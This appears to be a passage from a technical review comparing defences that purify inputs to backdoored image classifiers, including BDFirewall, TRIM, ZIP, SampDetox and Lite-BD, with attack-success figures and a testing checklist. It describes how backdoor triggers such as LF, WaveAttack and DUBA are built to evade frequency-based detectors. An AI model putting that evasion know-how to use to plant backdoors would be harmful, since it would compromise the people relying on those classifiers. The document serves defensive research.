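On CIFAR-10, BDFirewall cut the average ASR across the eleven attacks from 97.5% to 2.5%, with an average PA of 82.4%. CA fell from 92.0% to 87.7%. After purification, ASR was at most 4.5% for every attack, and PA was lowest for Blended and SIG, at just under 75% each.

PA for SIG was further below CA on CIFAR-100, at 38.59% compared with 59.31%. Li and colleagues also tried stronger stripes on CIFAR-10, with an amplitude of 40 brightness levels and three waves across the picture. PA fell to 59.12%, though the ASR was still only 7.67%.

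BDFirewall's lead over other purifiers is less certain, because ZIP and SampDetox did much worse in this comparison than in their designers' own tests. With ZIP, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 47% and was 81.10% for BadNets. With SampDetox, the ASR for SIG stayed above 90%.

Li and colleagues trained the networks only on artificial triggers, so the results depend on how well these resemble real ones. Replacing the usual BadNets patch with a 5 × 5 grid or a random 3 × 3 pattern made little difference, but all these patches contrast with the picture, as the artificial triggers do. BDFirewall failed against an attack that uses green cars as the trigger, where the colour belongs to the car itself. It did stop Refool's reflections and the PhysicalBA patch, which an attacker adds to an existing picture.

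### TRIM repaints one region at a time

TRIM, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, doesn't need to learn what triggers look like. It divides the picture into regions and tests what happens when each one disappears:

1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, divides the picture into objects, parts of objects and patches of texture.
2. TRIM skips any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture.
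3. A separate network describes each remaining region as a list of numbers. TRIM compares the list with a cache of regions from earlier pictures and reuses the earlier verdict if it finds a close match.
4. If there is no match, TRIM repaints that region alone and asks the protected model for a label. A change of label marks the region as suspicious, although erasing real content can have the same effect.
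5. TRIM returns to the original picture, repaints all the suspicious regions together and submits the result.

It fills small pictures by spreading colours inward from the edge of the hole, and large ones with Stable Diffusion.

In one of the paper's examples, a yellow square makes the model classify a cassette player as a tench, a fish. TRIM repaints the cassette door, a computer mouse, a sheet of paper and several other things in turn, and the label remains "tench". When TRIM repaints the yellow square, the label changes to "cassette player".

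The table shows percentages averaged over five attacks. ImageNet-10 seems to be Imagenette under another name, since both have the same numbers of training and test images.

| Dataset | CA before | CA after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.89 | 85.83 | 97.94 | 3.77 |
| ImageNet-10 | 81.58 | 76.81 | 78.45 | 5.06 |

The ImageNet-10 average includes an attack whose ASR was only 10.46% before any defence, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Excluding that attack, TRIM cut the average ASR from 95.45% to 4.85%. The comparison doesn't report PA, so it doesn't show how often the model gave the repaired images their true label.

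Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present TRIM as effective against blended triggers, with an ASR of about 6% for Blended on both datasets. But they describe all the triggers in this comparison as 3 × 3 pixels. If a trigger were blended over the whole image, TRIM would have no separate region to repaint, and it would skip any region large enough to contain the trigger. These results therefore don't overturn what Shi and colleagues found with BDMAE.

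TRIM is more convincing against large patches, which blurring often fails to break. With 7 × 7 patches on CIFAR-10, the average ASR over three attacks was 1.07% with TRIM and 63.93% with ZIP.

TRIM also depends on repainting only a few regions. In a test with a 24 × 24 patch on ImageNet-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised the share of candidate regions that TRIM repaints from 15% to 50%. CA fell from 78.5% to 38.2%, and ASR rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, perhaps because the model gave some of the badly damaged pictures the target label by chance.

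### Fragments and triggers that hide each other

TRIM did worst against the input-aware attack, cutting its ASR from 98.12% to 16.34%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy suggest that a pattern that changes with every picture is less likely to match the cache and harder to isolate. The cache can't be the whole explanation, because TRIM is supposed to test any region it doesn't recognise. The fragments that Sun and colleagues describe may matter more, because if the trigger lies across several regions, repainting one may leave enough of it to keep the target label. BDFirewall, which marks all suspicious pixels at once, reduced this attack's ASR to 3.47%, though with a different classifier.

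TRIM can still work when the trigger is split into several separate pieces. It cut the ASR of one such attack, known as a distributed attack, from 88.21% to 2.03%. Removing some of the pieces was apparently enough to change the label.

Two complete triggers in one picture are harder to find than one. Suppose either is enough to make the model answer "tench". When TRIM repaints one, the other still produces "tench", so the label never changes and TRIM marks neither region.

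If one of two triggers is stronger, TRIM can find it but may miss the weaker one, because repainting the weaker one alone changes nothing. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this limitation but expect the cache to help with later pictures, since TRIM can recognise the stronger trigger and concentrate on the remaining regions. In their test with two separate triggers, the ASR fell from 91.56% to 3.45%, but they don't claim this would hold for every pair.

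Repainting regions two at a time would expose a pair of triggers that hide each other, but TRIM finds about 50 regions in an ImageNet-10 picture, which make 1,225 pairs.

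## Checking what data a defence depends on

Miah and Bi's second complaint is that existing purifiers depend on particular datasets. This could mean any of four things:

- The designers trained the restoration model on the same dataset they used for testing, so the published results may not apply to other images.
- The user needs trigger-free images from the task to train or calibrate the defence.
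- The restoration model learned from general photographs and works well only on images that resemble them.
- The designers chose settings, such as the width of a blur, to suit one dataset or image size.

### Did ZIP and SampDetox use models trained on the test data?

On German traffic signs, ZIP and SampDetox sometimes beat Lite-BD. Miah and Bi respond that the diffusion models in both defences "are trained on the evaluation datasets themselves", whereas Lite-BD's super-resolution networks were trained on entirely different data. Miah and Bi don't name the diffusion models they ran.

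They are right about SampDetox. Yang and colleagues load a different pretrained diffusion model for each dataset, and they confirm that the one in their main CIFAR-10 tests was trained on CIFAR-10. With these models, clean accuracy (CA) fell by only about two points on average on each of their three main datasets. When Li, Zhu and colleagues compared SampDetox with BDFirewall, they similarly used the released model for CIFAR-10 and trained new ones for their other datasets.

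They seem to be wrong about ZIP as its designers, Shi and colleagues, tested it with a ready-made diffusion model from OpenAI. Shi and colleagues don't name the model's training images, which were most likely ImageNet photographs, or mention training it on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. But Yang and colleagues gave ZIP the same diffusion models as SampDetox to make their comparison fair, so ZIP had a model for each dataset in their tests. Miah and Bi may have done the same.

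ZIP can do well on traffic signs without a diffusion model trained on them. Using OpenAI's diffusion model, Shi and colleagues found that average CA fell only from 96.65% to 95.79%. Yang and colleagues measured a larger fall, from 96.9% to 92.2%, even though they gave ZIP a model for that dataset. But in tests by Yu and colleagues, who gave the defences no clean images from the task, CA fell much further, from 98.08% to 81.30%. The three teams used different attacks and trained their own classifiers, so these figures don't show which diffusion model is better.

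If OpenAI's diffusion model did learn from ImageNet, ZIP's results on Imagenette have a different problem: the model would have learned from most of the test images, even though nobody trained it for that test. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with about 3,900 test images in ten classes. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, or 500 for those ten, so most of Imagenette's test images must come from ImageNet's training set.

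Shi and colleagues call ZIP "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no knowledge of the attack and no sample images, clean or poisoned. This definition doesn't cover the diffusion model's training data, so it doesn't contradict Miah and Bi's charge. ZIP would still count as zero-shot if it used a diffusion model that someone else had trained on traffic signs. Miah and Bi also call Lite-BD zero-shot, but they mean that it needs no training and doesn't depend on a dataset.

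### What an unsuitable restoration model costs

Yang and colleagues tested this with faces. They trained backdoored classifiers to recognise 100 people, using 380 pictures of each from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then ran SampDetox with four diffusion models. The table shows percentages for the BadNets attack.

| Diffusion model learned from | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
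| No defence | 94.38 | 1.27 | 99.32 |
| The same set of faces | 92.06 | 91.65 | 1.36 |
| Another set of faces from MS-Celeb-1M | 90.27 | 89.73 | 1.31 |
| ImageNet | 55.47 | 52.06 | 1.57 |
| ImageNet, then fine-tuned on faces | 88.56 | 89.27 | 1.47 |

Replacing the task's own faces with other faces lowered clean accuracy (CA) by less than two points, but replacing them with general photographs lowered it by 37. A user therefore needs a model trained on the right kind of image, though not necessarily on the same dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed, so someone who checked only ASR would not notice that the model had become much worse at recognising people.

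SampDetox may make the problem worse, because it adds the strongest noise where the diffusion model reproduced the picture badly. If the model reproduces faces badly, SampDetox would presumably flag ordinary facial features as suspicious and damage them further.

The same substitution did much less harm on CIFAR-10, whose animals and vehicles also appear in ImageNet. Average CA was 88.6% with the CIFAR-10 model and 88.2% with the ImageNet model. Average poisoned accuracy (PA) for the five attacks with visible triggers fell more, from 81.6% to 73.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that clean images receive little noise in the second round, so any of the models can restore them, whereas visible triggers receive strong noise, which leaves more to rebuild. Fine-tuning the ImageNet model on 500 CIFAR-10 test images (5% of the test set) brought PA back to 81.6%. The evaluation excluded those images.

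### Two very different results for SampDetox on traffic signs

Miah and Bi measured an average CA of 87.5% on traffic signs after SampDetox, but Yu and colleagues measured 51.94%. An unsuitable diffusion model is an obvious possible cause, since the lower figure resembles the result for faces. The table shows how many points of CA each team lost with SampDetox.

| Tested by | Diffusion model | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Other dataset |
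|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | One for each dataset | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 (Tiny-ImageNet) |
| Miah and Bi | Described as trained on the test datasets | 15.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 (Fashion-MNIST) |
| Yu and colleagues | Not named | 11.2 | 46.1 | 0.5 (Imagenette) |

Yu and colleagues report almost no loss on Imagenette, more on the small CIFAR-10 pictures and a great deal on traffic signs. One would expect this pattern from a model trained on ImageNet, but they don't name the model, so this is a guess.

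The diffusion model's training data can't explain everything in the table. Miah and Bi lost 15.4 points on CIFAR-10 with a model they say was trained on CIFAR-10, while Yang and colleagues lost 2.3. Something else, perhaps the classifiers or how each team ran SampDetox, caused the 13-point difference. Someone could settle whether the training data matters for traffic signs by running SampDetox with two diffusion models on the same classifier, as Yang and colleagues did for faces.

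### Defences that need clean images

BDFirewall needs a small "proxy" dataset of clean images to train the networks that find patches and separate overlays. Yu and colleagues consider this requirement impractical in a strict black-box setting. They say BDFirewall uses the images to calibrate detection thresholds, but the algorithm that Li, Zhu and colleagues published has no such thresholds.

The objection is still fair, but a user could train those networks on unlabelled images. Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the proxy dataset as images with labels, but the training formulas use only the images and the artificial triggers pasted or blended into them. The user would still need to be confident that the images contain no real triggers, because the networks would learn to treat any trigger as normal content.

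Yu and colleagues make a similar objection to REFINE (2025), a defence that eliminates backdoor patterns by transforming inputs with a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another. They say REFINE relies heavily on clean images with the same distribution as the task's data, and they left it out of their comparison because it needs more than a black-box user has. Matching the distribution is a stricter requirement than having similar pictures. A hospital's own scans might not meet it if the provider trained its model on scans from another make of machine.

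SampDetox can also require clean images from the task, because Yang and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a diffusion model if no suitable one exists.

### Does general-purpose restoration solve the problem?

Lite-BD needs no images from the task because its restoration networks are ready-made. Miah and Bi's results differ greatly between datasets, although they conclude that the method is "dataset-independent". The table gives average CA, in percent, over ten attacks.

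| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN | 88.2 | 73.4 | 82.6 |
| Lite-BD with SwinIR | 86.3 | 79.3 | 90.6 |
| ZIP | 87.9 | 86.7 | 92.9 |
| SampDetox | 77.9 | 84.3 | 87.5 |

With Real-ESRGAN, Lite-BD had the highest clean accuracy (CA) of the four purifiers on CIFAR-10 and the lowest on the other two datasets. Fashion-MNIST's small greyscale images differ greatly from the photographs that restoration networks like Real-ESRGAN are usually trained on. The user no longer has to supply data, but the defence still works best on images similar to the restoration network's training data.

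These losses depend on the classifier as well as the restoration network. On traffic signs with Real-ESRGAN, CA fell from 94.9% to 61.3% for the classifier with the WaNet backdoor, but rose slightly, from 95.2% to 95.8%, for the one with the Blended backdoor. The restoration network was the same in both tests, so the classifiers must differ in how well they classify restored pictures. A customer has only one classifier, so an average over ten is a poor guide to how much accuracy they will lose.

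SemPurify also uses a general restoration model. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it lowered CA by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.4 on Imagenette and 7.3 on traffic signs. General-purpose restoration can therefore work fairly well on images outside its usual range, though CA again fell most on traffic signs. SemPurify's tagging network may be part of the reason. Its vocabulary is built on the 10,000 most frequent tags, which are unlikely to distinguish one speed limit from another.

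The transformation can also be a poor match for the images. Yang and colleagues tested purifiers on the Describable Textures Dataset, where the classifier has to rely on fine detail. Against BadNets, CA was 65.42% with no defence, 57.46% with SampDetox, 43.17% with ZIP and 33.17% with blurring alone. They say they gave ZIP the same diffusion models as SampDetox, so ZIP's larger loss probably comes from its blur, which removes the detail that distinguishes textures. ZIP's restoration step recovered only 10 of the 32 points lost to blurring.

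### Settings chosen for one dataset

A purifier that runs without clean images may still need them for choosing its settings. Shi and colleagues combined blurring with greyscale conversion on CIFAR-10 but used blurring alone on traffic signs and Imagenette. They don't explain the difference, though colour is useful for recognising road signs. Someone applying the method to a new kind of image has to make the same choice and needs some clean images to test it on.

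ZIP's λ, which controls how soon the method stops relying on the blurred picture, was chosen partly by how closely purified images matched the originals. A user could make this comparison with unlabelled pictures, but the best λ also depends on the attack.

The intermediate scale that Miah and Bi recommend for Lite-BD may not suit other kinds of images. They report similar trends on all three of their datasets but don't state the range they used. A scale that preserves a 32-pixel picture of a lorry could erase a small fracture from an X-ray.

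### A checklist for unusual images

The designers of ZIP, SampDetox, BDFirewall, SemPurify and Lite-BD tested none of these purifiers on medical scans. The closest evidence in their papers is the tests on faces and textures, where CA fell by as much as 39 and 22 points respectively with a diffusion-based purifier. Someone with scans, satellite images or microscope slides should therefore test a purifier on their own images before using it:

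1. Find out which restoration model the code loads and what it learned from. The name of the defence is not enough, since different teams have run ZIP with different diffusion models.
2. Check that the model accepts the images without losing information. Many medical scans have thousands of brightness levels, but models for ordinary photographs usually accept only 256. Large scans may also have to be shrunk or cut into pieces.
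3. Collect a few hundred images that an attacker is unlikely to have touched, send each one to the API before and after purification, and count how often the label changes. This doesn't require correct labels, because CA can't fall by more than the share of labels that change. With 400 images and a change rate of 10%, the margin of error is about three points either way.
4. Have an expert look at the images whose labels changed, especially those from rare or serious classes. A restoration model trained on ordinary pictures could smooth away a small lesion or draw detail that was never there, and an average over all images could hide this.
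5. Repeat the test with the transformation alone. If most of the loss is already there, try a gentler transformation. If restoration makes the result worse, look for a restoration model trained on similar images.
6. If no suitable model exists, fine-tune one on clean images from the task. Five hundred were enough for CIFAR-10, but scans may need more. Keep these images separate from those used to measure the loss, and make sure they carry no triggers, or the model may learn to draw the trigger.

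If the loss is still too large, a purifier that repaints only suspicious regions, such as BDMAE, may be safer, though it stops overlay triggers less reliably than patch triggers.

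## Removing triggers hidden in spatial frequencies

Miah and Bi also complain that earlier purifiers neglect the frequency domain. In their own tests, shrinking a picture and enlarging it again, the first stage of Lite-BD, broke most triggers but left SIG's stripes and the smooth LF pattern working more than 94% of the time. Both triggers cover the whole picture, so repainting one region would not remove them either. They are easier to separate from the picture in the frequency domain, which describes the picture as a sum of waves.

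### An image as a sum of waves

The brightness along a row of 32 pixels forms a curve, which is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 16 cycles across the row, each with its own strength and position. The limit is 16 because a wave needs at least two pixels per cycle, one light and one dark. A whole picture is also a sum of waves, each completing *u* cycles from top to bottom and *v* cycles from left to right. Waves with few cycles (low frequencies) make up gradual changes such as the shading of a sky, and waves with many cycles (high frequencies) make up edges and fine texture.

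The discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each wave a picture contains. For a colour channel with *H* rows and *W* columns, it is

*F*(*u*, *v*) = Σ *x*(*h*, *w*) exp(−2π*i*(*uh*/*H* + *vw*/*W*))

where *x*(*h*, *w*) is the brightness at row *h* and column *w*, *i* is the square root of −1, and the sum runs over all the pixels. The exponential is a compact way of writing a cosine wave and a sine wave together. The formula multiplies each pixel by the value of the wave at that point and adds up the results. If the picture gets lighter and darker in step with the wave, the total is large. Otherwise most of the products cancel.

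Each *F*(*u*, *v*) is a complex number whose amplitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. *F*(0, 0) is the sum of all the brightness values, so it is proportional to the picture's average brightness. The inverse transform rebuilds the picture exactly, so one can delete or change some of the waves and turn the result back into a picture.

SIG's trigger is a single wave. If its stripes complete six cycles across a 32 × 32 picture, they affect nearly every column of pixels but only two of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, *F*(0, 6) and its mirror image *F*(0, −6). Deleting those two would remove the stripes and change little else.

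Researchers also use two related tools, the discrete cosine transform (DCT) and wavelet transforms. The DCT, which is part of JPEG compression, describes a picture using only cosine waves. Wavelet transforms separate coarse detail from fine detail and record where in the picture each detail lies.

### Why most triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues used the DCT to compare clean pictures with triggered ones. In natural photographs, the strength of the waves falls roughly with the square of their frequency, so waves eight times finer contribute about 1/64 as much. Triggers stand out at high frequencies, where natural photographs contain little. A small patch is sharp and isolated, and building such a shape takes waves of many frequencies. The details of an overlaid photograph are unrelated to those underneath, so neighbouring pixels differ more than usual. Some invisible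 triggers are themselves fine noise.

The detector's training examples included clean pictures altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and faint overlays. One version of the detector trained on DCT spectra and another on ordinary pixels. On CIFAR-10, the DCT version caught 90.5% of pictures with a BadNets patch, while the pixel version caught 1.4%.

The detector also rejects clean pictures, and how many depends on its training data. Half of each test set was clean, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the published scores. A detector trained on German traffic signs wrongly flagged about 12% of clean signs, while one trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63%. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 detector on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced its rate to about 17%.

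Some triggers leave little trace even at high frequencies. In *WaveAttack* (2024), Xia, Yue and colleagues tested a frequency-based detector against eight attacks. The detector caught every BadNets image but only 0.12% of WaNet's, probably because WaNet's smooth warp moves the picture's existing detail around without adding much more.

### Making a smooth trigger

An attacker might try to avoid these traces by blurring an existing trigger. Zeng and colleagues tried this with random patches and natural images. The blurred triggers had an average attack success rate of only 75.54%, and accuracy on clean images was 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for an unattacked network.

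Searching for a trigger that was smooth from the start gave a better result. The search begins with a blank pattern and a classifier that has no backdoor. It repeatedly changes the pattern to push pictures towards a target label, and removes the high frequencies after each change. The finished pattern is called LF. A network trained with LF as the trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.25% and an accuracy of 84.54% on clean images. The network learns the features in LF very quickly. The ASR reached about 95% within one pass through the training data, when training accuracy was still below 30%.

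Smooth triggers can still be detected. After Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on LF images, it detected about 89% of low-pass-filtered triggers it had not been trained on. They estimated that it would limit LF's ASR to 19.72%. Fine-tuning on one ordinary filtered patch worked much less well, because the detector then recognised that patch but not other smooth triggers.

Smooth triggers are older than LF. Although SIG is known for its stripes, Barni and colleagues used a ramp for handwritten digits, making the background slightly brighter from left to right. They switched to stripes for traffic signs because a ramp is hard for a network to detect in a busy photograph. Blurring or shrinking the image hardly affects a ramp, since each pixel is already close to the average of its neighbours.

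### Later frequency-domain attacks

LF is smooth but leaves visible marks on the picture. Later attackers tried to hide the trigger from both people and frequency-based detectors, and together they have used most parts of the spectrum.

In *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), the attacker mixes some of another photograph's low-frequency amplitudes into the picture but keeps the picture's own phase. Phase largely determines where edges and shapes appear, so the layout stays the same. Feng and colleagues designed the attack for medical images, including kidney scans in which the backdoor makes a network label tumour tissue as healthy kidney. On photographs of skin lesions, its attack success rate was 99.53%.

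*A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DUBA, an attack that leaves its trigger mainly in the picture's phase. The attacker uses wavelets to add fine detail from another picture, then restores the clean picture's amplitudes, so a detector that checks only amplitudes would find little. The attacker then mixes the triggered picture with the clean one after applying the DCT twice to each. Because the DCT is linear, this gives the same result as mixing the pictures directly, so the step only makes the trigger fainter.

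WaveAttack puts its trigger in the finest diagonal detail. In each 2 × 2 block of pixels, it brightens two diagonally opposite pixels and darkens the other two by the same amount. This doesn't change the block's average, so halving the image's width and height by averaging each block should remove the trigger, apart from errors caused by rounding and by pixels already at maximum or minimum brightness. A trigger designed in the frequency domain therefore isn't necessarily hard to remove by resizing.

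Xia and colleagues tested WaveAttack against two smoothing filters, neither followed by restoration. The figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Filter | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55 | 100 |
| Gaussian | 72.94 | 16.72 |
| Wiener | 69.58 | 77.08 |

Unlike a Gaussian filter, which smooths everything equally, a Wiener filter smooths less where brightness varies strongly, so it may have treated the trigger as real texture. The attacker also makes the trigger much stronger in use than in training, as in DUBA and some of Barni and colleagues' tests, so a purifier may have to remove a stronger signal than the one the model learned from.

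Several newer attacks use low or carefully chosen frequencies. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for frequencies and strengths that work without access to the model. It uses low frequencies because, according to its abstract, compression and filtering can break earlier frequency-domain triggers. *BadViM* (2025) measures how much each frequency affects the predictions of Vision Mamba, a type of image network, and puts the trigger in the frequencies with the greatest effect. *SFIBA* (2025) changes frequency amplitudes within a block of the picture, so its trigger is also local. *3S-Attack* (2025) aims to hide the trigger in the picture's meaning as well as in its pixels and spectrum. *FreqDoor* (2026), an attack on models that take images and text, spreads amplitudes from another picture over selected bands and keeps the original phase.

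### Which waves survive resizing

A picture shrunk to 16 pixels wide can hold at most eight cycles of a stripe pattern, so the six-cycle stripes that Barni and colleagues used on their 32-pixel traffic signs still fit. The table shows what happens to vertical stripes when each pair of neighbouring columns becomes one.

| Cycles across 32 pixels | Cycles across 16 pixels | Strength left |
|---|---|---|
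| 2 | 2 | 98% |
| 6 | 6 | 83% |
| 10 | 6 | 56% |
| 14 | 2 | 20% |
| 16 | None | 0% |

Stripes with more than eight cycles are now too fine to represent, so what remains of them appears as a coarser pattern. For example, a ten-cycle trigger becomes a weaker six-cycle one, which a network trained on ten cycles may not respond to. A six-cycle trigger keeps its frequency and most of its strength.

The user would have to shrink the picture to less than 12 pixels wide to remove a six-cycle stripe by shrinking alone. That would leave under 14% of the original pixels, too few for a restoration model to do much with. Smooth patterns such as LF would survive even that, because most of their strength is in waves with fewer cycles.

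A stronger blur is a poor defence against smooth triggers. Blurring weakens high frequencies more than low ones, and photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so a blur strong enough to remove the trigger also removes most of the picture.

Resizing can still disrupt striped triggers if the picture stays small, as it does in ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture and pads it to fill the frame. In Miah and Bi's tests on CIFAR-10, ShrinkPad cut SIG's ASR to 0.1% but left LF's at 96.8%. SIG's six cycles across the shrunken picture are equivalent to about seven across the padded frame, so the stripes soon get out of step with the ones the network learned. LF's smooth pattern changes much less when it shrinks by an eighth. Lite-BD returns the picture to its original size, which restores the stripes' original frequency.

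### How Lite-BD filters one band at a time

Lite-BD's second stage tries to delete the trigger's frequencies and keep all the others. Since the user doesn't know which frequencies those are, it tries different ranges in turn:

1. Ask the protected model to label the picture after shrinking and enlarging. If the label has changed from the one for the original picture, stop, because the first stage seems to have worked.
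2. If the label is the same, apply the Fourier transform to each colour channel and arrange the coefficients with *F*(0, 0) at the centre and the highest frequencies at the corners.
3. Measure each coefficient's distance from the centre, with the corners at a distance of 1, and divide the coefficients into *n* rings, or bands, of equal width.
4. Make *n* copies of the spectrum. In each copy, set one band to zero and leave the rest alone. This operation is a band-stop filter.
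5. Turn each copy back into a picture and ask the model to label it.
6. If one copy gets a different label, use that copy. If several do, use the one that lost the highest frequencies, since fine detail usually matters less for recognising an object.
7. Sharpen the edges of the chosen copy, or smooth it with a filter that preserves edges. If no copy gets a different label, treat the input as clean and return the original.

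Miah and Bi do not specify *n*, but an example with ten bands shows how the filter would find SIG's stripes. In the spectrum of a 32 × 32 picture, the corner is √(16² + 16²) ≈ 22.6 steps from the centre. The six-cycle stripe is six steps from the centre, or 6/22.6 ≈ 0.265 of the way to the corner, which puts it in the third band, from 0.2 to 0.3. Deleting that band removes 76 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel, including the two that make up the stripes.

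Miah and Bi describe SIG's trigger as having high-frequency components, but at six cycles it is nearer the middle of the spectrum than the edge. They don't give the frequency they used, and BackdoorBench's *attack.SIG*, a standard implementation of the attack, lets testers adjust both frequency and strength. Still, the stripes survived Lite-BD's first stage, as they would if their frequency were low enough to remain in the smaller picture.

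Choosing *n* involves a trade-off. Wide bands are more likely to contain the whole trigger, but deleting one does more damage to the picture. Narrow bands do less damage but may leave part of the trigger behind, and each additional band adds a query. If the lowest band begins at zero frequency, deleting it removes the average brightness and the broadest areas of light and dark, so the model may well change its answer for almost any picture.

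### What each stage contributes

Miah and Bi tested the two stages separately and together on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images for each attack, using Real-ESRGAN for restoration. The figures are percentages.

| Attack | Resizing only, ASR | Filtering only, ASR | Both, ASR | Filtering only, PA | Both, PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.0 | 98.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 92.1 |
| Blended | 3.8 | 84.2 | 1.4 | 14.2 | 84.5 |
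| WaNet | 6.6 | 98.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 89.3 |
| SIG | 95.3 | 3.2 | 22.6 | 63.2 | 48.4 |
| Clean-label | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 86.8 |
| BppAttack | 2.4 | 98.7 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 90.7 |
| Trojan | 11.3 | 69.1 | 3.6 | 27.2 | 83.7 |
| LF | 94.4 | 21.1 | 11.1 | 68.9 | 74.8 |
| Poison-Ink | 16.5 | 88.0 | 5.8 | 12.7 | 85.4 |

Filtering alone is a poor general defence. A BadNets patch contains many frequencies, so deleting one band leaves most of the patch in place. But filtering did well against SIG and fairly well against LF, the two triggers that resizing missed. For Trojan and Poison-Ink, it cut the ASR that remained after resizing by about two thirds.

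Using both stages works better than using one, except against SIG. With filtering alone, the ASR was 3.2%, but resizing first raised it to 22.6% and lowered PA by 15 points. Real-ESRGAN may be the reason, because it redraws the picture as well as enlarging it. If it changes the shape of the stripes, they are no longer a single wave and may spread into several bands. In Miah and Bi's main results for CIFAR-10, Lite-BD had an ASR of 35.6% against SIG with Real-ESRGAN but 1.1% with SwinIR, so the order of the stages is not a problem in itself. A designer could avoid the risk by filtering the original picture as well as the restored one, but this would double the number of candidates.

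The main results differ from the stage-by-stage test even for the same version of Lite-BD:

| Attack | ASR, stage test | ASR, main results | PA, stage test | PA, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 22.6 | 35.6 | 48.4 | 42.8 |
| LF | 11.1 | 1.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |

With 1,000 images, the margin of error for these ASRs is about two or three points, so the choice of images can't explain the differences. Lite-BD did worse against SIG in the main results but better against LF, so neither test was consistently easier. The two tests may have used different scale factors or bands. Whatever the cause, 1.6% is not a precise estimate of how often LF will get past Lite-BD.

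Results also vary with the classifier. On MobileNetV1, a small network, Lite-BD cut SIG's ASR to 0.4%, but PA was only 26.2%, compared with 72.9% accuracy on clean images before the defence. On a vision transformer, PA against SIG was 26.5%. The filter stopped the attacker from choosing the answer in most of these cases, but the user still usually got a wrong answer.

### Does a changed label reveal a trigger?

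Lite-BD treats a changed label as a sign of a trigger, but cleaning can also change the label of a clean picture, and testing more bands makes this more likely. Suppose deleting any one of ten bands changes the label of 3% of clean pictures. If these changes were independent across bands, 26% of clean pictures (1 − 0.97¹⁰) would change label at least once. In practice, the same difficult pictures would probably change label for several bands, which would lower the total. It could range from 3%, if every band affected the same pictures, to 30%, if each band affected different ones.

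Most changed labels could then be false alarms. Suppose one input in 100 carries a trigger, and filtering changes the labels of 90% of triggered inputs and 26% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, 90 triggered and about 2,570 clean ones would get new labels, so only about 3% of the changed labels would come from triggered inputs. If filtering changed the labels of only 3% of clean inputs, that share would still be only 23%.

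Lite-BD replaces each picture it flags with the copy that changed the model's answer. A false alarm on a picture the model had classified correctly therefore produces a wrong label.

A change of label also doesn't mean the model has recovered the true one. When Miah and Bi used filtering alone against SIG, 3.2% of triggered pictures kept the target label and 63.2% got their true label. The remaining third got another wrong label, yet Lite-BD's rule counts these as successes too.

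Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reduce the same problem in TRIM by leaving large regions untested. Lite-BD could similarly exclude the lowest frequency bands, which contain most of the picture. But smooth triggers such as LF are in those bands, so the second stage would miss the triggers it is most needed for.

A user with some clean pictures could measure how often deleting each band changes their labels. If deleting a band rarely changes the label of a clean picture, a change when that band is deleted from a new picture would be better evidence of a trigger than a change from deleting a band that often affects clean ones. The user could also log the labels before and after filtering. In an all-to-one attack, the model gives triggered pictures the same target label, and filtering changes it to many different ones. If most of the changed labels in the log were originally "speed limit", that would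 be much stronger evidence of a backdoor than any single change, unless speed-limit signs were hard for the model to recognise.

### Have other purifiers neglected the frequency domain?

Designers of earlier purifiers considered frequency-domain triggers. Yang and colleagues included SIG and LF among the ten attacks in their preliminary study for SampDetox. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested BDFirewall against SIG, LF and WaveAttack. Shi and colleagues based ZIP's blur on findings by Zeng and colleagues, and the blur is a frequency operation even though it acts on pixels.

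Before Lite-BD, *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) proposed two defences that alter the input's frequency spectrum, along with an attack on frequencies to which the model is sensitive.

The complaint is a fairer criticism of how purifiers work than of what their designers tested. ZIP removes high frequencies, and SampDetox adds noise according to how visible a trigger is. Neither can delete a low or middle band without affecting the others. Miah and Bi's comparison suggests that this limitation matters, although other papers report quite different results for LF. Each cell in the table gives ASR and then PA, in percent.

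| Purifier | SIG, CIFAR-10 | LF, CIFAR-10 | SIG, traffic signs | LF, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | 92.0 / 7.9 | 74.8 / 25.4 | 69.7 / 41.3 | 87.6 / 23.9 |
| SampDetox | 30.7 / 30.9 | 40.0 / 51.1 | 62.2 / 45.1 | 51.0 / 52.7 |
| Lite-BD with Real-ESRGAN | 35.6 / 42.8 | 1.6 / 89.3 | 2.6 / 61.5 | 0.0 / 77.7 |
| Lite-BD with SwinIR | 1.1 / 51.6 | 1.6 / 89.3 | 4.0 / 62.6 | 0.0 / 77.5 |

Lite-BD had the highest PA against both triggers on both datasets. Its advantage over ZIP is expected mathematically, since ZIP's blur leaves smooth patterns and broad stripes mostly intact.

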